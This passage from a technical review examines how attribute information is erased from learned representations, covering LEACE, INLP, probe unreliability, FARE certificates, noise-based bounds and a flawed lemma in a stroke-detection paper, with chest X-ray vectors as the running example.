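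A hospital that labels all the vectors it plans to release can avoid the third problem by fitting the edit on those vectors. When He and colleagues tried this in an exploratory analysis, the logistic regression fell to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups. The neural network's conditional AUROC was 0.655, which is a real gain in privacy over the 0.740 for LEACE fitted in the same way, but still well above chance.

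The case for TC-LEACE is weaker when the attribute and the task are only weakly associated. In the third of CelebA pairs with the strongest associations, it removed about two thirds of the linear task loss that came from pairs of people who differed in the attribute. Across all CelebA pairs, the improvement did not reach the significance threshold that He and colleagues had set in advance.

### A probe that relies on the wrong features

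Correlation can also mislead a researcher who uses a probe to decide what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use the task's features even if it could predict the attribute perfectly without them. They make three assumptions:

- The representation consists of separate task features and attribute features.
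- A linear classifier can predict the attribute perfectly from the attribute features alone.
- For the cases closest to that classifier's boundary, a linear classifier can also predict the attribute from the task features.

Their probe maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. Four cases are enough to show what goes wrong. The sign of the first number is the attribute, and the sign of the second is the task label:

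| Case (attribute feature, task feature) | Distance from boundary, attribute feature only | Distance from boundary, both features | Left after deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the attribute feature classifies every case correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two features is also always correct but has a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. If a researcher then deletes the direction this probe uses, the first and third cases become identical and their task labels can no longer be recovered, while the attribute can still be read from the other two. A second round would delete everything. This happens even though the attribute and the task label are uncorrelated across the four cases.

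Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP's first step can mix task and attribute features, and that enough steps can destroy the whole representation. For adversarial training, they prove that an encoder that keeps attribute features can leave the adversary with the same accuracy as one that removes them, and still have a larger margin on the task, so training may produce the encoder that keeps the attribute features. These proofs assume a fixed original representation and, mostly, classifiers that maximize the margin.

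### What happened in experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on networks that didn't have to meet the assumptions. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Two others used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute. A fourth, artificial task was to detect number words, and the attribute was text length. They varied κ, the share of cases in which the task and attribute labels agreed, from 50% upward.

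They began with "clean" task classifiers, trained on data in which the attribute never varied and so could not help predict the label. A good removal method should not reduce such a classifier's accuracy. INLP eventually reduced accuracy on the artificial task to 50% at every value of κ, and did so faster when κ was higher. It did the same on the sentence task for every κ above 50%, and on the tweets accuracy fell below 60%. The task classifier stayed fixed in these tests, so retraining it might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

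Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. With κ at 80% in the artificial task, accuracy began to drop after several rounds of INLP. By then, changing only the length of a text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP began.

After adversarial training on the sentence task, the classifier still relied on negation, even though a probe's accuracy for negation had stopped falling at a level that depended on κ. Successful removal would also leave the probe's accuracy at such a level, because the task features alone predict negation with accuracy κ. When both labels are evenly split, κ equals the label-only ceiling.

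To detect such reliance, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses only the minority cases, in which the usual association between attribute and task fails, such as contradictions without negation words:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|.

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority cases right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. In the artificial task, where the researchers could change the attribute directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in predictions. By this measure, adversarial training reduced but did not end the reliance on negation, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. It also made a clean classifier start to use the attribute.

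Kumar and colleagues argue that a probe's success after removal doesn't necessarily mean the removal failed, because the task classifier may not use what the probe finds. This is a fair point about a single classifier, but it doesn't help a hospital that releases its vectors, because recipients can train other classifiers on them. Correlated labels also can't explain the leaks that Elazar and Goldberg found, since they balanced their data so that the task label did not predict the attribute.

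### Replies from the authors of erasure methods

In a comment on the forum post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Ravfogel, the first author of INLP, accepted that cases like those of Kumar and colleagues exist but said that the methods work in practice. The post gives some reason for caution. After its author deleted the direction that a linear classifier used to detect gender in GPT-2, a new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%. When the author trained the projection against an adversary instead, deleting one direction reduced accuracy to about 50%.

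In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues agree that INLP does needless damage. To remove part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still didn't finish, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. LEACE uses group averages instead of a probe's boundary, which fixes the four-case example. There, it replaces the attribute feature with the negative of the task feature, which leaves the task feature intact and makes the result fully independent of the attribute.

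LEACE can't avoid losing some accuracy on the task when the labels are really correlated, as the X-rays show, but the loss is often small. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from biographies, accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their true profession also fell, from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. LEACE doesn't control differences within professions, such as this gap.

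Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, train a probe for the attribute and one for the task together, and require their directions to be perpendicular. This discourages the attribute probe from using task features, and they report better results than earlier methods on two image datasets and one text dataset. The method depends on the two concepts, or at least their informative parts, occupying perpendicular directions. The later paper on SPLINCE also acknowledges that this approach gives up the guarantee against linear classifiers.

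Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, separate the attribute from the task before erasing the attribute. They measure how much harder the task becomes to predict when LEACE removes the attribute, and train a transformation of the vectors to reduce this interference. Existing erasers then kept much more of the task information. Accuracy on the combination of task label and attribute with the lowest accuracy rose by 21.89 points on average, while the attribute remained about as detectable as before. A transformation can separate features, but it can't change how often tubes and pneumothorax occur together, so the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved still applies.

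### Which baseline to use

If recipients must not be able to infer the attribute by any route, the right baseline is a guess that ignores both the vectors and the task label. For the chest tube, that guess has an AUROC of 0.5 and a loss of 0.264. This standard also suits an organization that wants every later classifier to treat the two groups at equal rates. The organization has to accept losing task information, and it shouldn't release task labels with the vectors, because the two together may reveal the attribute even if the vectors alone do not.

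If the hospital has decided to share the diagnosis, it should compare the probe with what the diagnosis already reveals. A recipient who learns that a patient has a pneumothorax can raise their estimate of the probability of a tube from 7.4% to 39%, and no edit to the vectors can prevent that. The baseline is therefore an AUROC of 0.5 within each diagnosis, or a loss of 0.160. A probe with a loss of 0.200 would prove a leak under the first standard but not under this one, while a loss below 0.160 would prove conditional leakage. Giving each image's class to the discriminators, as described earlier, applies the same standard to attacked inputs.

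Neither baseline suits a developer who only wants one classifier to ignore the attribute. That developer should check the classifier's accuracy on the minority cases or, where possible, change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes.

The conditional standard is harder to test because testing it requires enough images of every combination of tube and pneumothorax. Only 170 Dunedin images show a tube without a pneumothorax. Even if the hospital kept all of them for testing, leaving none for training, a probe that guessed at random could easily have an AUROC anywhere from 0.46 to 0.54 among images without a pneumothorax.

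## Which procedures do give a guarantee?

A procedure gives a guarantee if it produces an upper limit on what anyone could infer from the representation, and that limit is correct with a stated probability, such as 95%. Researchers call this limit a certificate. A probe's accuracy with a margin of error is not a certificate, because the margin applies only to that probe. Some certificates for encoders with few possible outputs assume almost nothing about the data. A useful certificate for ordinary continuous vectors needs either further assumptions or added noise.

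### Five requirements

Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements for a practical certificate, which they state as a limit on the parity gap of every later classifier:

1. It holds with high probability for the sample that the hospital actually has. A bound on the average over all possible samples gives no assurance about this one.
2. It holds for a sample of limited size. Many published bounds depend on the optimal adversary's accuracy, which researchers then replace with the accuracy of a trained network.
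3. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.
4. It assumes nothing about the classifiers that recipients will train.
5. Someone has calculated it on real data and obtained a useful value. No parity gap can exceed 100 points, so a certificate of 100 points is worthless.

They argue that no earlier method for fair representations met all five. Their own method, FARE, does, but it still requires cases drawn independently from the population the certificate is meant to cover. A hospital with several X-rays per patient would have to count patients, not images, and a certificate based on patients in Dunedin would not cover patients in another city.

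### How FARE works

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. People with the same answers end up in the same cell, and everyone in a cell gets the same vector. The tree adds questions that lower the score

(1 − γ) · 2p(1 − p) + γ · (0.5 − 2r(1 − r)),

averaged over the new cells, where p is the share of people in a cell with the task label and r is the share with the attribute. The first part is small when nearly everyone in the cell has the same task label. The second is small when the cell contains equal numbers from both groups. The setting γ determines how much the second part counts.

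With a limited number of cells, the optimal adversary is no longer out of reach, because the hospital can count how many people from each group are in each cell. By Bayes' rule, the adversary's balanced accuracy is

For a binary attribute Z, the highest balanced accuracy any classifier can achieve from the cell alone is BA* = Σ P(cell) · max( P(Z = 0 | cell) / 2P(Z = 0), P(Z = 1 | cell) / 2P(Z = 1) ).

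The hospital can only estimate these probabilities, so FARE replaces each one with a cautious limit:

1. On the training data, find a lower limit for each group's share of the population. FARE uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for samples of any size.
2. On separate validation data, find an upper limit for each group's share of each cell. Divide it by twice the lower limit from step 1, and keep the larger of the two results for the cell. Call this t.
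3. On separate test data, average t over all the people. Add a margin for sampling error, (largest t − smallest t) · √(ln(1/ε) / 2n), where n is the number of people and ε is the chance of error allowed for this step. The result, S, is an upper limit on BA*.
4. The certificate is 2S − 1, which no classifier's parity gap can exceed.

The chances of error in the first three steps add up to at most 5%, so the certificate is correct with probability at least 95%.

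Here is an example with invented counts. Each of the three datasets has 10,000 people, half of them with the attribute, and the tree has three cells. The allowed chances of error are 1% for step 1, 3% for step 2 and 1% for step 3. Step 1 gives a lower limit of 48.71% for each group's share. The validation data give the following results:

| Cell | With attribute | Without attribute | Larger share | Upper limit for that share | t |
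|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,200 | 1,800 | 55% | 57.03% | 0.585 |
| B | 1,750 | 1,750 | 50% | 52.19% | 0.536 |
| C | 1,050 | 1,450 | 58% | 60.55% | 0.622 |

If the test data have the same proportions in each cell, the average t is 0.577 and the margin is 0.001, so S is 0.578 and the certificate is 15.7 points. An adversary who guesses the larger group in every cell is right for 54% of the validation sample, which suggests a parity gap of 8 points. The other 7.7 points allow for sampling error. With the same proportions, the certificate would be about 34 points if each dataset had 1,000 people and 8.7 points if each had a million.

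The limits in step 2 also protect individuals, which an average can't do. In this example, the hospital can be 97% confident that nobody who sees only a person's cell can justifiably be more than 61% sure of that person's attribute.

### Certificates on real data

Jovanović and colleagues examined one set of representations of the Heritage health records in detail, with age as the attribute. An ordinary neural network predicted the task label with 79.3% accuracy and had a parity gap of 26.2 points, while the certificate was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to make the gap as large as possible. Some had larger gaps than the neural network, but all stayed below the certificate.

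Restricting the encoder reduces accuracy. In the main experiments, FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of a classifier trained on the original data. The loss was larger when the tree was trained for one task and recipients used the cells for another. Jovanović and colleagues tried five such tasks on the health records and compared FARE with three methods that have no certificate. When they required a measured gap of at most 20 points, the best of the three was 0.5 to 5.6 points more accurate than FARE. With a limit of 5 points, FARE was at least as accurate as the others.

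The certificates on these new tasks were often weak. Where the measured gap was at most 5 points, the certificates were 12 points on three tasks but 43 and 57 on the other two. Where it was at most 20 points, they ranged from 48 to 73. Part of the difference between the certificates and the measured gaps is an allowance for sampling error. The rest arises because the certificate covers classifiers designed to separate the groups, while the measured gap comes from a classifier trained only to do the task.

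A tree with few cells has tighter certificates but loses more detail. In one example with US census records, six cells were enough to predict income with 75.1% accuracy, with a gap of half a point. One cell contained everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science, so a recipient could not tell the managers in it from the scientists.

It would be difficult to certify that information about the chest tube had been removed, because tubes are rare and the dataset is small. Suppose the hospital divided the 19,237 Dunedin images into three equal parts, each with about 474 tubes, and allowed the same chances of error as in the example. Even if the encoder put every image in a single cell, which would reveal nothing, FARE's procedure would give a certificate of about 24 points, because it estimates the share of tubes in both step 1 and step 2 and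 has to allow for error in each estimate.

Trying many encoders also weakens the guarantee. If a hospital calculates certificates for 20 tree encoders on the same data and publishes the lowest, it should allow each certificate a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%.

### Why ordinary vectors are different

Suppose an encoder can produce a trillion different vectors, all equally common, and the hospital has a sample of 10,000 patients. The chance that any two of them share a vector is about 1 in 20,000. Now compare two possibilities:

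- Each patient's attribute is a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the vector. The optimal adversary's balanced accuracy is 50%.
- Someone tossed a coin once for every possible vector, and the result fixes the attribute of every patient who has that vector. The optimal adversary knows all the results and is always right.

As long as no vector occurs twice, the sample in both cases consists of 10,000 different vectors, each with a random attribute, so no calculation on the sample can tell the two cases apart. A procedure that gave a low upper limit in the first case would give the same limit equally often in the second, where it would be wrong. A certificate valid for every distribution must therefore be close to 100 points in both cases. The same argument rules out a useful upper limit on mutual information, which is zero in the first case and 0.693 nats in the second.

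Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*. If an encoder has k equally common outputs, the chance that a new person's output did not occur in a sample of n people is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. With a million outputs and 10,000 people, that chance is 99%. Their lower limit on the error of any auditor (anyone who estimates the leak from a sample) has almost the same form, but replaces k with a measure of how much the representation reveals about the input. When an encoder gives every input a different vector, for some distributions the vectors reveal the attribute completely and no auditor can detect it.

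An estimate of the best achievable error may approach the true value as the sample grows, but no rate of improvement is guaranteed for all distributions, and no sample size is large enough to make the estimate accurate for every one. FARE avoids this problem by putting many people in each cell, so it would be obvious if everyone in a cell had the same attribute value.

Real encoders are unlikely to resemble a table of secret coin tosses. Similar X-rays usually get similar vectors, so what a probe learns from one patient can help it predict the attribute for the next. But a certificate that relies on this requires an assumption about how smoothly the attribute's probability changes from one vector to another, which the hospital can't verify from its sample. HSIC, the dependence measure used by some nonlinear erasers, can be bounded from a sample without assuming smoothness, but in the second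 case it would be close to zero even though the optimal adversary is always right.

### Adding noise

Random noise makes the vectors smoother by force. Gitiaux and Rangwala add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the representation. If no vector is longer than r before the noise, and the sample has n people in each group, their auditor's estimate of the largest possible parity gap falls short of the true value by an average of at most

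4 · exp(r² / 2σ²) / √n.

The bound doesn't depend on how many numbers the vector contains, but it grows extremely fast as the noise gets weaker. The table shows how many people a hospital would need to bring the bound down to 5 points. It also shows the highest possible accuracy for recovering evenly split yes-or-no facts from the noisy vector, both when the vector contains one fact and when it contains 100 independent facts of equal strength, each with its own direction.

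| r/σ | People needed in each group | Accuracy, one fact | Accuracy, each of 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,400 | 84.1% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 349,000 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 52 million | 99.9% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 460 trillion | over 99.9% | 69.1% |

A vector that serves one task can therefore tolerate enough noise for the bound to be useful, but a general-purpose vector can't. Gitiaux and Rangwala found no strong evidence that noise worsened the trade-off between fairness and task accuracy. However, they tested on standard fairness datasets with few tasks, so their results don't show what would happen to a hospital's general-purpose X-ray vectors.

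The bound also fails the first of the five requirements, because it limits the average shortfall over many possible samples. And it assumes that recipients get only one noisy copy of each vector. Someone with 100 copies, each with fresh noise, could average them to reduce the noise by a factor of ten.

Another approach uses noise to limit mutual information, which in turn limits the parity gap. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) gives a formula that connects the two. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, tried to use the formula to certify results on the Adult census records. They wanted to be 90% confident that no classifier's gap would exceed 20 points. Under the formula, mutual information had to stay below 0.0044 nats to meet that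 limit.

They met the limit, but the representation became much less useful, and they concluded that the method was too conservative to be practical. One reason is that the formula is about four times stricter than necessary, since Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.0177 nats for the same gap. The more important reason is that the quantity they could calculate is an upper limit on everything the representation reveals about the input, not only what it reveals about the attribute. If that total is at most 0.0044 nats, nobody can predict any evenly split task label from the representation with more than about 55% accuracy. Even the looser limit would allow only 59%.

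### Certificates that rest on assumptions

If the hospital knew the distribution of each group's vectors, it could calculate the optimal adversary's accuracy. Balunović and colleagues come close to this with normalizing flows, which are reversible encoders that let the hospital calculate a vector's probability density exactly from the density of its input. The hospital still has to estimate the density of the inputs, and Jovanović and colleagues point out that it can do this with known confidence only under restrictive assumptions about smoothness.

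Kairouz and colleagues assume that each group follows a normal distribution, with different averages but the same covariance. Suppose the groups are equally large and the representation is a single number, with averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The optimal adversary then guesses the group correctly 84% of the time. Adding noise with a variance of 3 lowers this to 69%, and reaching 55% takes a variance of about 62. For longer vectors, Kairouz and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed amount of noise among the numbers. The numbers whose averages differ most between the groups get the most noise, and those that already vary a lot may get none.

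In simulations with 32 numbers per person, an encoder that learned how much noise to add came within about 0.7 points of the theoretical optimum. On the Adult records, where the assumption doesn't hold, Kairouz and colleagues report only the measured accuracy of a classifier.

A wrong assumption can make this kind of certificate meaningless. In an earlier example, the representation was 1 or −9 in one group and −1 or 9 in the other. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. A tester who assumed normal distributions would conclude that the optimal adversary was right half the time, even though each value identifies the group with certainty.

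Other certificates hold only if the recipient uses a particular kind of model. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and some others cover only kernel methods. They are of little use to a hospital that gives its vectors away, because it cannot control which models recipients train.

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* has a bound with no such restriction. The paper proves that if H is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the representation is known, in bits, every adversary has an error rate of at least

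H / (2 log₂(6/H)).

The hospital would need to know the true H, which it can't calculate from a sample. The bound is also loose. If the attribute is evenly split and independent of the representation, H is 1 bit and the true error rate is 50%, but the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at least 19%.

Another guarantee concerns the training procedure. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) penalizes distance covariance, another measure of dependence, and proves under stated assumptions that, as the sample grows, the dependence in the learned representation approaches that of the best possible trade-off, which may not be zero. If the best trade-off between diagnosis and privacy still reveals many of the tubes, then even with unlimited data, a hospital would end up with a representation that reveals them too.

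### Assuming an optimal adversary

Luo and colleagues' main method, FRG, lets users choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the confidence level. FRG uses one part of the data to train an encoder and then an adversary that predicts the attribute. It uses the other part to measure the adversary's parity gap and calculate an upper confidence limit for that gap. If the limit is below the chosen gap, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't test another encoder on the same data.

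The proof assumes that the adversary is optimal, but Luo and colleagues use a trained network. The confidence limit accounts for sampling error in that network's gap, but not for the difference between the network and a better adversary. In the coin-toss example, the network would do no better than chance on new patients, so FRG would almost certainly approve vectors that reveal everyone's attribute.

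In experiments on three datasets, FRG kept the measured gap below the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, including for classifiers trained to predict the attribute. It also tended to be more accurate than FARE when the limit was small. Luo and colleagues criticize FARE's certificates as loose, often several times larger than the gap the user wanted. But FARE's certificates cover every possible classifier, while FRG's guarantee does so only if its adversary is optimal. The experiments also used only 20 training runs per setting, too few to confirm the 90% figure for any one setting. A method that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of no failures in 20 runs.

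### A lemma about discriminators

Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, make a stronger claim about what a classifier's accuracy can prove. Their system detects strokes from video and sound, and adversarial training is meant to remove age, gender and posture from its representation. One of their lemmas says that if a discriminator (a classifier that predicts one of these attributes) has an accuracy of 0.5 + ε, the mutual information between representation and attribute is at most

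2ε² log G + H(Z) · (ε + O(ε²)),

where G is the number of groups. O(ε²) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as ε².

The lemma is false as stated because it doesn't require the discriminator to be optimal. Suppose an evenly split binary attribute is written directly into the representation, and the discriminator gives the same answer for everyone. Its accuracy is 0.5, so ε is zero and the lemma implies that there is no mutual information, when in fact there is 1 bit, the maximum possible.

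The proof uses the optimal discriminator, but adding that condition to the lemma wouldn't make it correct. A representation that reveals the attribute for a fraction 2ε of people and is blank for everyone else is a counterexample. The optimal discriminator is right about everyone in the first group and half of the others, so its accuracy is exactly 0.5 + ε. The mutual information is 2ε bits, but for small ε the lemma's upper bound is only about ε bits. The error comes from a late step in the proof that reverses two inequalities, one of them Pinsker's.

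A correct version is easy to prove for two groups of equal size. If the optimal adversary misclassifies a given vector with probability m, at least 2m bits of uncertainty about the attribute remain. The average of m over all vectors is 0.5 − ε, so at least 1 − 2ε bits of uncertainty remain on average and the mutual information is at most 2ε bits. The example with blanks reaches this limit.

Sha and colleagues trained new discriminators on the frozen representation. The discriminators reached 33.3% accuracy for three age groups and 50.0% for gender and posture, which Sha and colleagues treat as confirmation that the attributes are gone. Nothing shows that the discriminators were optimal, so neither the lemma nor its corrected version establishes that these scores are an upper limit.

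The corrected version works with FARE, which gives an upper limit on the optimal adversary's accuracy. In the three-cell example, that limit was 0.578. If the groups are exactly equal in size, the cells therefore reveal at most 0.157 bits about the attribute, with the same 95% confidence.
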